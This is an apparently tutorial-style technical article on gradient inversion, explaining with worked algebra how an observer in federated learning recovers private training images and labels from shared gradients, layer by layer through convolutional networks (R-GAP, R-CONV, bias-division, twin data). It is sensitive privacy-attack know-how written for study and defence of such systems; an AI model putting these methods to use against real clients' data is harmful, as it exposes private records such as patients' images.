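# Recovering inputs from the gradients of convolutional networks layer by layer, and how the error grows with depth

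## Shared gradients, and a convolution written as a matrix

Gradient inversion recovers training data from the gradient that a neural network computed on it. For each adjustable number (weight) in the network, the gradient contains a derivative, which is the rate at which the network's error (loss) changes with that weight. Training uses these rates to decide how to adjust the weights. Some systems send out the gradient instead of the data to keep the data private, so recovering the data from the gradient defeats their purpose. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, one family of methods starts at the network's output and solves one system of linear equations per layer until it reaches the image.

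### Federated learning and the observer

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle: a central server sends the current model to the participants (clients), each client trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model and sends that out again. The paper states that the updates do not reflect private information about users, but it also lists gradient leakage among the attacks on such systems. The algebra below contradicts the first claim by showing that gradients can reveal private information.

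Hospitals are the standard example. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, describe several hospitals that train a model jointly without sharing patients' records. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, client $j$ computes a gradient $g_j$ on its own examples and the server updates the weights by

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j,$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The server averages the gradients, but it receives them one by one.

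The observer in this literature is usually that server, and it is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol and sends out an unaltered model, then tries to learn what it can from the replies. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, specify that the observer knows the architecture, the weights at the start of the step and the gradient, but has no access to the client's data and no prior knowledge of what such data look like. Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, instead make one of the participants the observer, and Zhu and colleagues point out that any client can be the observer when clients pass gradients directly to their neighbours.

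A malicious server, by contrast, tampers with the weights before sending them so that the returned gradient leaks more. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats such attacks separately, partly because clients can detect the tampering, and describes honest-but-curious conduct as the assumption behind most deployed federated systems. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) still tests a passive, honest-but-curious server alongside a malicious one, in a single round of FedSGD.

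It is realistic to assume that the server follows the protocol, but computing the gradient on a single image makes the observer's task much easier. Clients normally average gradients over a batch of examples. Many also use FedAvg, in which the client takes several training steps and then uploads the resulting model. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats FedAvg as the field's reference baseline. After one step, the observer can recover the gradient by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and dividing by $-\eta$. After several steps, the difference mixes gradients taken at different weights, so the equations in this procedure no longer hold exactly. Most of the evidence on layer-by-layer recovery comes from the easy case of one image, one step and a small network.

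### A layer and its gradient

A layer multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $z = Wx$, then applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each entry of $z$. The result, $\sigma(z)$, is the input of the next layer. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each entry of $z$, which fits the same form if $x$ has one extra entry fixed at 1. Common activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero; leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small constant such as 0.01; and the sigmoid, which maps every value to a number between 0 and 1. Earlier layers are those nearer the image.

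Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, which the client applies from the last layer to the first. Its working quantity is the output gradient $\delta = \partial \ell/\partial z$, the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to a layer's output before activation. Two formulas do all the work. For layer $i$ of a fully connected network,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}, \qquad \delta_{i} = \left(W_{i+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{i+1}\right)\odot \sigma'(z_{i}),$$

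where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The first formula turns an output gradient and an input into the gradient of the weights. The second carries the output gradient one layer back.

The client sends $\partial \ell/\partial W$ for every layer but does not share $x$ or $\delta$. An observer who has obtained $\delta_{i+1}$ can multiply it by $W_{i+1}^{\top}$, because the weights are public within the system. The observer also needs the factor $\sigma'(z_i)$, which depends on the private data. For the usual activation functions, this derivative can be computed from $\sigma(z_i)$, which is the input of layer $i+1$. For ReLU, the derivative is 1 where that input is positive and 0 where it is zero. The observer therefore has to recover the input of layer $i+1$ before it can write down the equations for layer $i$, so the procedure runs from the last layer to the first.

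In a fully connected layer, every input entry has its own weight to every output entry, so the weight gradient given by the first formula reveals a great deal about the input. The gradient of the weight from input $k$ to output $j$ is the single product $\delta_j x_k$. Each row of the gradient is therefore the whole input scaled by one number, and that number is the gradient of the row's bias.

### The convolution as a matrix

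A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe two differences from a fully connected layer. A convolution is sparse, because each output depends on only a few inputs, and it reuses parameters, because the same weights apply at many positions.

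It is still a linear operation, so a matrix can represent it. Take a one-dimensional input of four entries and a kernel of two weights, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The kernel fits in three positions:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & w_1 & w_2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & w_1 & w_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $x = (1, 3, 2, 5)$, the output is $z = Wx = (-1, 4, -1)$. The matrix has twelve entries but only two free parameters. Images work the same way once their pixels are listed in one long vector. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) rewrites a 2×2 kernel on a 3×3 input as a matrix with 4 rows and 9 columns. Dumoulin and Visin use a 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 input, which gives a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns in which each of the nine weights appears four times. Backpropagation through the layer again multiplies by the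 transpose of this matrix.

The gradient of the weights is where the convolution parts company with the fully connected layer. When one number occurs in several places, its derivative is the sum of the derivatives at all those places. Suppose the output gradient in the small example is $\delta = (1, 2, -1)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = \delta_1x_1+\delta_2x_2+\delta_3x_3 = 1+6-2 = 5,$$
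$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = \delta_1x_2+\delta_2x_3+\delta_3x_4 = 3+4-5 = 2.$$

The gradient of a fully connected layer of the same size would contain twelve separate products, and the input could be read from any row. The convolution's gradient has only two entries, 5 and 2, each a sum over positions, and neither reveals any single entry of $x$.

The sums are still linear equations in the unknown input, with coefficients that come from the output gradient:

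$$Kx = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 2 & -1\end{pmatrix}x = \begin{pmatrix}5\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

These are the gradient equations, and the equations $Wx = z$ are the weight equations. An observer can use the weight equations once it has recovered $z$ from the later layer. Papers call the two kinds gradient constraints and weight constraints.

How many equations of each kind a layer supplies depends on its dimensions. Images have channels (red, green and blue in a colour photograph), a layer normally has several kernels, or filters, and each filter spans all the input channels and produces one output channel. The stride $s$ is the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time, and padding adds $p$ zeros at each edge. For an input of width $i$ and a kernel of width $k$, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

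$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Consider a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and a first layer of twelve 5×5 filters with stride 2 and padding 2. The layer has 12 × 25 × 3 = 900 weights, hence 900 gradient equations, far fewer than the unknowns. Its output is 16×16 in each of twelve channels, hence 3,072 weight equations.

Zhu and colleagues relied on the first of these counts when they wrote that the leak from fully connected layers could not extend to convolutional ones, because the features far outnumber the weights. That is true of many layers near the image, but not of all layers. In *R-CONV*, Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024) work through a 2×2 kernel on a 3×3 input, where each filter yields four gradient equations in nine unknowns. Three filters yield twelve equations, which can be enough to solve for the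 input because each filter adds sums over the same pixels with different coefficients.

### Rank, conditioning and error

Counting equations is only a first check, because some equations may follow from others. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains. The matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ has rank 1, since the second row is twice the first. The matrix $K$ above has rank 2 and the input has four entries, so the gradient equations alone cannot determine the input.

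The null space is the set of changes to the input that leave every equation satisfied. For $K$ it contains $(1,0,1,2)$. Adding this to the true input gives $(2,3,3,7)$, for which the gradient equations still give 5 and 2, but which does not satisfy the weight equations. The weight equations have their own null direction, $(1,2,4,8)$, but $K$ does not map it to zero, so the five equations together have rank 4 and only the true input satisfies them all. A layer is rank-deficient when the rank of its equations is less than the number of input entries.

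The pseudo-inverse of a matrix gives an answer whether or not a unique solution exists. When equations conflict, it returns the least-squares solution, which for $x=1$ and $x=3$ is $x=2$. When many inputs fit equally well, it returns the one with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared entries). For the gradient equations above, it returns about $(0.83,\,2,\,-0.17,\,-0.33)$. This satisfies both equations exactly but is far from $(1,3,2,5)$, so checking the equations alone would not reveal the error.

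The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.01 has those entries as its singular values, so its condition number is 200. With right-hand side $(2,\,0.01)$, the solution is $(1,1)$. An error of 0.01 in the second entry is about 0.5% of the right-hand side's length, but it changes the solution to $(1,2)$, an error of about 71%. The relative error grows by a factor of about 141, below the maximum of 200 set by the condition number.

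A low condition number limits the effect of noise only on the part of the input that the equations determine. Both singular values of $K$ equal $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45, so its condition number is 1, the lowest possible. The pseudo-inverse's estimate was still far from the input, even without noise, because the rank of $K$ is too low to determine the whole input.

The papers repeatedly use two measures of the final error. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the recovered and true values. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and each is off by 0.01, the MSE is 0.0001. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale as $10\log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. The PSNR in the same example is 40 dB, and a higher PSNR means a smaller error.

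Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, found that people could not see the difference between recovered and true images when the MSE was about $10^{-4}$ or below. This threshold is a useful guide, but MSE is an average, so one pixel in a hundred off by 0.1 gives the same MSE as every pixel off by 0.01. MSE also depends on the pixel scale, which papers do not always state. Zhu and Blaschko report an MSE of 1.4 for one network, which is impossible between two images that both stay within 0 and 1. Either the recovered values fell outside that range, which a pseudo-inverse does not prevent, or the scale was different.

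### From the bias formula to R-CONV

The algebraic approach predates the search-based one. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) warned that gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. They also introduced the formula that recovers a fully connected layer's input by dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient. DLG, the 2019 method of Zhu and colleagues, attacked convolutional networks by searching for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. Fan and colleagues then wrote recovery as a noisy system of linear equations, and Zhu and Blaschko built R-GAP, which solves weight and gradient equations together at each layer of a convolutional network. *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2021) introduced COPA, which also solves linear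 systems at each layer. In *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, Chen and Campbell (2022) developed a framework that draws on both the algebraic and search-based approaches. R-CONV (2024) uses only gradient equations, so it can handle activation functions that are not fully invertible, such as ReLU. Its 2025 extension, R-CONV++, adds support for larger images and small batches. In the R-CONV++ paper, Eltaras and colleagues describe R-GAP as mainly a method for fully connected layers, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where Zhu and Blaschko derived it for convolutional networks and tested it on them. *No More Guessing* (2026) correctly lists R-GAP as the analytical attack that showed recovery from convolutional networks at batch size one.

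Fan and colleagues proved their results for fully connected layers and added, in a footnote and an appendix, that any convolutional layer can be converted into a fully connected one by stacking shifted copies of the kernel. Zhu and Blaschko, who wrote R-GAP, objected that a convolutional network yields only gradients summed over positions, so it supplies far fewer valid gradient equations than the fully connected network with the same matrix, and a rank analysis of one does not carry over to the other. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) repeats the criticism.

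The objection is correct, as the small example shows. In the forward direction, the 3×4 matrix $W$ computes the convolution exactly. In the backward direction, the linear system of Fan and colleagues needs the gradient of each of the twelve matrix entries, but the client sends only the two sums, 5 and 2. A bias would not help, because the convolution shares it across positions too, and its gradient is $1+2-1=2$. Dividing the weight gradients by it gives 2.5 and 1, which are only weighted averages of input entries, with the output gradient as weights.

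The damage to the 2020 paper is limited. Its reconstruction experiments used the published DLG code, so they did not depend on the conversion, and its authors themselves warned that solving the linear system directly is numerically unstable when the bias gradients are close to zero. Their error bound is also still useful. They write the system as $Bx = g$, where $B$ holds the bias gradients and $g$ the weight gradients, and suppose that noise $E_B$ and $E_g$ disturbs the two. If $\lVert B^{-1}E_B\rVert < 1$, the recovered input $x^*$ satisfies

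$$\frac{\lVert x^*-x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} \le \frac{\kappa(B)}{1-\lVert B^{-1}E_B\rVert}\left(\frac{\lVert E_B\rVert}{\lVert B\rVert}+\frac{\lVert E_g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

where $\kappa(B)$ is the condition number. Nothing in this inequality is special to fully connected layers. It holds for any square system with a unique solution, including one that an observer assembles from a convolution's weight and gradient equations, and it covers errors in the coefficients as well as in the right-hand side. Both matter in a layer-by-layer method, where the coefficients themselves come from an earlier, imperfect recovery. Fan and colleagues went further and concluded that noise large enough to break the condition is guaranteed to defeat reconstruction. Their proof does not establish that. When the condition fails the bound stops applying, and the error may be large or small.

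## Starting at the output: the label and the input of the fully connected layer

Most image classifiers end in one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features from the convolutional layers into a score for each class. The observer must first recover the input of the first fully connected layer, which is the last convolutional layer's output after activation. In the same step, the observer must find the output gradient to carry back to that convolutional layer.

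### Reading the label from the signs

A network with $C$ classes outputs $C$ scores, $z_1,\dots,z_C$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the true class. Write the label as a vector $y$ with 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere (a one-hot label). Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i.$$

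Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so this output gradient is negative at the true class and positive at all the others. If the last layer has a bias, the bias gradient is the same vector, and the observer can identify the label by finding its one negative entry.

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed how to get the label from the weight gradient instead. Row $i$ of that gradient is $(p_i-y_i)\,x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input. After ReLU or a sigmoid, $x$ has no negative entries, so only the true class's row is negative. If $x$ has mixed signs, the true class's row still points the opposite way from every other row, so the observer can identify it by its negative dot product with each of them. In 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets, using an untrained LeNet (a small convolutional network), the rule always found the right label. DLG, which searches for the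 label and the image together, found it in 79.1% to 89.9% of runs. The rule needs a separate gradient for each example.

The method also needs one-hot labels. Label smoothing shifts a little of the label's weight from the true class to the others, and mixup blends two images and their labels. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Liang and He, 2024) points out that either technique can make the true class's entry positive. For example, a smoothed label of 0.9 and a predicted probability of 0.95 give an entry of +0.05.

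They also found that the rule can fail with ordinary one-hot labels. Its accuracy was between 95.6% and 100% on three datasets with ResNet50, a much deeper network than LeNet. The failure occurs when an untrained network puts practically all its probability on a wrong class. Only two rows of the gradient are then non-zero, and they are equal and opposite, so comparing them cannot show which belongs to the true class. A two-class softmax always has this problem because it has only two rows. A bias gradient resolves it by giving the signs directly.

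### Dividing by the bias gradient

Row $j$ of the weight gradient is $\delta_j x^\top$, and the gradient of the bias $b_j$ is $\delta_j$ itself, because raising $b_j$ raises $z_j$ by the same amount. Dividing the first by the second leaves the input:

$$x^\top = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_j}\Big/\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} \qquad \text{for any } j \text{ with } \delta_j \neq 0.$$

This is the formula of Phong and colleagues. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, the true class is the third, and the input of the last layer is $(2,-1)$. The output gradient is $(0.2, 0.5, -0.7)$, and the client sends that vector as the bias gradient along with the weight gradient

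$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2\\ 1.0 & -0.5\\ -1.4 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the third entry of the bias gradient is negative, so the label is 3. The rows of the weight gradient give the same label, since the third row's dot products with the first two are both negative, $-0.70$ and $-1.75$. Dividing the third row by its bias gradient entry, $-0.7$, gives the input $(2,-1)$, and dividing either of the other rows by its own entry gives the same input. An auditor can check this input by computing the softmax of $Wx+b$, which must reproduce the probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$.

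The derivation does not depend on the loss or on any later layer. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) make the general point that the input of a fully connected layer follows from the gradients wherever the layer sits, provided that at least one entry of its output gradient is non-zero. If a network has several fully connected layers with biases, an observer can therefore start at the first of them, without the label. R-CONV, as Eltaras and colleagues describe it, begins this way. It takes the bias gradient as $\delta$, divides to obtain $x$, and computes $W^\top\delta$, the gradient with respect to $x$, for use in the last convolutional layer.

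Chen and Campbell showed that an observer can also recover the input of a fully connected layer without a bias, provided the observer already has the layer's output gradient from the layers after it. Their lemma for layers with a bias requires the bias to be non-zero, which is stricter than necessary. The formula uses only the gradient of the bias, which exists even when the bias is zero.

The formula is nearly exact on a single image. In *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning*, Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020) applied it to a network whose only hidden layer had one unit. The average error per pixel was below $10^{-8}$ on photographs and on images of white blood cells. Because that layer was connected directly to the pixels, one division gave the whole image. In a convolutional network, the same division gives only the features that enter the fully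 connected layer. *ARES* (2026) derives that, on a batch, the division gives a weighted average of the examples' inputs to that layer.

### When the bias gradient is close to zero

Dividing by the bias gradient $\delta_j$ turns an error $e$ in the weight gradient into an error $e/|\delta_j|$ in the recovered input. In the example, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.014 in the third row and to 0.05 in the first. With a bias gradient of 0.001, it would grow to 10. If a hidden unit with ReLU outputs zero, its weight and bias gradients are zero, so its row contains no information about the input.

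At the last layer the true class always offers the safest row. The entries of $p-y$ sum to zero, so the true class's entry is as large as all the others together. To reduce noise, Zhu and Blaschko suggest averaging the copies of $x$ from all the rows, but a plain average gives the worst rows as much weight as the best. Suppose that each entry of the example's weight gradient carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the bias gradient is exact. The plain average then has an error of about 0.019, worse than the 0.014 of the third row alone. Least squares gives more weight to rows with larger bias gradients,

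$$\hat{x}^\top = \frac{\sum_j \delta_j\,(\partial \ell/\partial W_j)}{\sum_j \delta_j^2},$$

and brings the error down to about 0.011.

Choosing a different row doesn't help when every entry of the output gradient is small, as happens at the last layer when the network is confident and correct. If the true class has probability 0.999, the largest entry is 0.001 in size, and errors grow a thousandfold. Geiping and colleagues observed much smaller gradients in trained networks than in untrained ones, so observers may not be as accurate on trained networks as they are on untrained ones.

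How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Ordinary rounding does little harm, because computers store small numbers with about the same relative precision as large ones. Errors of a fixed size do more harm. Examples are noise that the client adds for protection and the rounding error left when the observer computes the gradient by subtracting old weights from new ones. A 32-bit weight near 0.1 can be off by about $4\times10^{-9}$. Dividing by a learning rate of 0.01 raises the error to $4\times10^{-7}$, and then dividing by a bias gradient of 0.001 raises it to $4\times10^{-4}$. Any such error also enters the equations for the earlier layers.

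### Two classes and no bias

Removing the bias disables the division at the last layer, since the observer no longer has $\delta$. R-GAP gets around this for networks that distinguish two classes with a single output. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, let $f$ be the input of the last layer and $w$ its weights, and define

$$\mu = y\,(w\cdot f), \qquad \ell = \log(1+e^{-\mu}).$$

$\mu$ is positive when the network classifies the image correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. The derivative of the loss is $\ell'(\mu) = -1/(1+e^{\mu})$, so the last layer's weight gradient is $y\,\ell'(\mu)\,f$. If $f$ has no negative entries, the sign of this gradient reveals $y$. The scale of $f$ is still unknown, and it depends on $\mu$.

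The observer finds $\mu$ by taking the dot product of the weights and their gradient:

$$w\cdot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \mu\,\ell'(\mu) = \frac{-\mu}{1+e^{\mu}}.$$

The observer knows every number on the left side. After solving for $\mu$, the observer divides the weight gradient by $y\,\ell'(\mu)$ to obtain $f$. Equation 35 in the appendix of the R-GAP paper misprints $\ell'(\mu)$ as the product above, $-\mu/(1+e^\mu)$. The correct derivative is $-1/(1+e^\mu)$. Code that follows the misprint returns $f/\mu$ instead of $f$.

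The equation for $\mu$ can have two solutions. When $\mu$ is negative, meaning the image is misclassified, the right side is positive and takes each value only once, so the solution is unique. When $\mu$ is positive, the right side falls from 0 to about $-0.278$ at $\mu\approx1.28$, then climbs back towards 0, so it takes every value between $-0.278$ and 0 twice. For example, if the true $\mu$ is 2, the product is $-2/(1+e^2)\approx-0.238$, but $\mu\approx0.74$ gives the same number.

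Near the turning point, the two solutions merge and the curve is so flat that a small error in the product can noticeably change $\mu$. At $\mu = 1.28$, an error of 0.0001 in the product can change $\mu$, and therefore the scale of the recovered input, by about 2%.

### Twin data

The other layers might be expected to show which solution is right. In a network without biases whose activation functions are all ReLU or Leaky ReLU, they cannot. Multiply the image by a positive number $s$. Every layer's input is then $s$ times as large, the slopes of the activation functions stay the same, and $\mu$ becomes $s\mu$. The output gradients change by the factor $\ell'(s\mu)/\ell'(\mu)$. Each weight gradient is a product of output gradients and inputs (or a sum of such products in a convolution), so it changes by the factor

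$$\frac{s\,\ell'(s\mu)}{\ell'(\mu)}.$$

This factor equals 1 exactly when $s\mu$ and $\mu$ give the same value of $\mu\,\ell'(\mu)$, as they do when $s\mu$ is the second solution. With $\mu=2$ and a second solution of about 0.74, $s$ is about 0.37. Multiplying every pixel value of the original image by about 0.37 therefore produces an image with the same gradient in every layer. Zhu and Blaschko call such a copy twin data.

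They describe the twin as smaller than the true input, but this is true only when the true $\mu$ is above about 1.28. If the true $\mu$ is 0.74, the twin is about 2.7 times as large as the true input, and an observer who knows the range of pixel values may be able to rule it out. When the prediction is confident, the twin is faint, and at $\mu=6$ its pixel values are about 200 times smaller than the true ones. Without noise, recovering the twin still breaches privacy, because it shows the same picture at a different brightness.

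Twin data also affect attacks that search for an image, because the gradient alone does not distinguish the true image from its twin. Zhu and Blaschko used R-GAP to construct the twin of an image, added some noise, and started DLG from the result. DLG converged to the twin. They argue that a random starting image also tends to be closer to the twin than to the true image, and that this partly explains why DLG depends so strongly on where it starts. Their experiment does not test that explanation, because the search started near the twin and not from a random image.

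A bias on the last layer removes the ambiguity. With $\mu = y\,(w\cdot f+b)$, the bias gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{-y}{1+e^{\mu}}.$$

Its sign gives the label, and its size always decreases as $\mu$ increases, so each size corresponds to one value of $\mu$. The two candidates, $\mu=2$ and $\mu\approx0.74$, now have different gradients, with sizes of about 0.119 and 0.324.

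### More than two classes

Twin data are mostly a problem for two-class networks. With three or more classes and a one-hot label, the rows of the last layer's gradient that belong to wrong classes are $p_i x^\top$, so comparing them gives the ratios between the wrong classes' probabilities. Scaling the image changes those ratios. For example, if two wrong classes have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, halving every pixel value in a bias-free ReLU network halves the scores and changes the ratio from 0.4 to $\sqrt{0.4}\approx0.63$. A scaled copy can therefore have the same gradient only if all the wrong classes are equally probable. This makes twin data a weak explanation for DLG's failures on ordinary datasets with ten or more classes.

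Soft labels, such as those from smoothing and mixup, bring the ambiguity back. In a last layer without a bias, each row of the gradient is the input times an unknown number, so the observer has to find one scalar, $\lambda = 1/(p_r-y_r)$ for some row $r$. Any trial value of $\lambda$ gives an input, which in turn gives a label. Wang and colleagues proved that the entries of this label always sum to 1, so checking the sum cannot rule out wrong values of $\lambda$. Requiring the entries to be nonnegative is not enough either, since in one of their examples every $\lambda$ from $-2.00$ to $-1.33$ gave a valid label.

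The observer needs to know what kind of label the client uses, because the search for $\lambda$ depends on it. In a smoothed label all entries except the largest are equal, so Wang and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ that makes those entries as equal as possible. For mixup they leave out the two largest entries and compare the rest. This recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the labels on ResNet50 and three datasets, but only 88.3% in one test on an untrained AlexNet. They then worked back through a four-layer fully connected network without biases and recovered 100 images for each kind of label, with an average PSNR of 51.3 dB for smoothing and 66.8 dB for mixup. In trained networks the search sometimes fails because $p_r$ is so close to $y_r$ that $\lambda$ lies outside the range searched.

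## Solving for the input of one convolutional layer

After working back through the fully connected layers, the observer has the last convolutional layer's output after activation and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. R-GAP turns these into two sets of linear equations for the layer's input, solves them together, and repeats this one layer closer to the image.

### The recursive step

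Suppose the observer has recovered $x_{i+1}$, the input of layer $i+1$, and the output gradient $\delta_{i+1}$. Write $g_i$ for the weight gradient of convolutional layer $i$, listed as one long vector. The algorithm of Zhu and Blaschko then runs as follows:

1. Undo the activation: $z_i = \sigma_i^{-1}(x_{i+1})$.
2. Carry the output gradient back: $\delta_i = (W_{i+1}^{\top}\delta_{i+1})\odot\sigma_i'(z_i)$.
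3. Arrange the entries of $\delta_i$ into the matrix $K_i$, so that $K_i x_i = g_i$.
4. Stack the weight equations on the gradient equations:
$$A_i = \begin{pmatrix} W_i\\ K_i\end{pmatrix},\qquad r_i=\begin{pmatrix} z_i\\ g_i\end{pmatrix}.$$
5. Apply the pseudo-inverse: $x_i = A_i^{\dagger}\, r_i$.
6. Stop if layer $i$ is the first, since $x_i$ is then the image. Otherwise go back to step 1 for layer $i-1$, using $x_i$ and $\delta_i$.

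The first two steps depend on the activation function. The table lists what the observer needs for four common functions, including tanh, which maps every value to a number between −1 and 1.

| Activation | $z$ from the recovered value $x$ | Slope $\sigma'(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | $x$ if $x\ge 0$, otherwise $100x$ | 1 if $x\ge 0$, otherwise 0.01 |
| Sigmoid | $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ | $x(1-x)$ |
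| Tanh | $\frac12\ln\frac{1+x}{1-x}$ | $1-x^2$ |
| ReLU | $x$ if $x>0$, unknown if $x=0$ | 1 if $x>0$, otherwise 0 |

Least squares can return values outside the activation's range. If it returns 1.02 for a value that came out of a sigmoid, the next round fails at step 1, because no $z$ produces 1.02. Trimming the value to just below 1 works poorly because a small change in the trimmed value changes $z$ a lot, from about 6.9 at 0.999 to about 9.2 at 0.9999. COPA, the method in *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification*, avoids the problem by making $z_{i-1}$ the unknown and minimising $\lVert A_i\,\sigma(z_{i-1}) - r_i\rVert^2$. Every candidate then has a valid inverse, but the problem becomes nonlinear, so COPA has to search for the minimum.

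Step 3 is the least familiar. Just as $W_i$ holds shifted copies of the kernel, $K_i$ holds shifted copies of the output gradient. For a layer with stride $s$ and no padding, counting positions from zero, the row for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{f,c,a,b}} = \sum_{p,q}\delta_{f,p,q}\;x_{c,\;sp+a,\;sq+b},$$

where $f$ is the filter, $c$ the input channel, $(a,b)$ the weight's place in the kernel and $(p,q)$ the output position. For a 2×2 kernel on a 3×3 input with pixels $x_1$ to $x_9$, the first row reads $\delta_1x_1+\delta_2x_2+\delta_3x_4+\delta_4x_5$. The R-CONV paper by Eltaras and colleagues works through this case but misprints the last coefficient of every row as $\delta_1$, and code that follows the misprint builds the wrong $K$.

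Each gradient equation involves only one input channel, and the coefficients are the same for every channel. A weight equation involves all the channels, because each filter sums its results across them.

If the layer has a bias, the observer subtracts it from $z_i$ before step 4. The observer can also quickly check step 2 by summing the filter's output gradient over all positions, since the sum should equal the bias gradient.

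### A layer with four inputs

As an example, suppose a one-dimensional layer has the kernel $(1,-1)$ and the true input $(1,2,0,1)$. Its output is $z=(-1,2,-1)$. The activation is a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative values, instead of the usual 0.01, to keep the numbers small. The next layer therefore receives $(-0.5,2,-0.5)$. It is fully connected, with one output, weights $(2,0,2)$ and an output gradient of 1.

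The observer knows all of the next layer's numbers, the kernel, and the kernel's gradient $(1,3)$. Doubling the negative entries of $(-0.5,2,-0.5)$ recovers $z=(-1,2,-1)$, where the slopes are $(0.5,1,0.5)$. Multiplying these slopes entry by entry by $(2,0,2)$, the gradient passed back from the next layer, gives $\delta=(1,0,1)$.

The weight equations are

$$x_1-x_2=-1,\qquad x_2-x_3=2,\qquad x_3-x_4=-1.$$

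The three equations leave one of the four unknowns free. If we write $x_1 = t$, every solution has the form $(t,\,t+1,\,t-1,\,t)$. The kernel measures differences between neighbours, so adding the same amount to every entry leaves the output unchanged. The pseudo-inverse of $W$ alone gives the solution with $t=0$, which is $(0,1,-1,0)$. This has the correct pattern but the wrong brightness.

The gradient equations are $x_1+x_3=1$ and $x_2+x_4=3$. Substituting the solutions of the weight equations turns them into $2t-1=1$ and $2t+1=3$. Both give $t=1$, so the input is $(1,2,0,1)$. The gradient equations can determine $t$ because the entries of $\delta$ do not sum to zero.

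R-GAP does all this at once with the stacked system

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&1&-1&0\\0&0&1&-1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\\-1\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ are independent, so the pseudo-inverse equals $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$, and applying it means solving $A^\top A\,x=A^\top r$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1&0\\-1&3&-1&1\\1&-1&3&-1\\0&1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}x=\begin{pmatrix}0\\6\\-2\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

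The only solution is $(1,2,0,1)$. If this layer is not the first, the observer uses this input and the vector $W^\top\delta=(1,-1,1,-1)$ to solve for the input of the preceding layer. Step 2 multiplies the vector by the slopes of the preceding activation.

The two gradient equations agreed on $t$ because, in a layer with one filter, the dot product of the kernel and its gradient always equals the dot product of $\delta$ and $z$. Both products add up the same terms in a different order. Here the first is $1-3=-2$ and the second is $-1-1=-2$. An auditor can compare the two products before solving anything, and a mismatch means that $z$ or $\delta$ is wrong.

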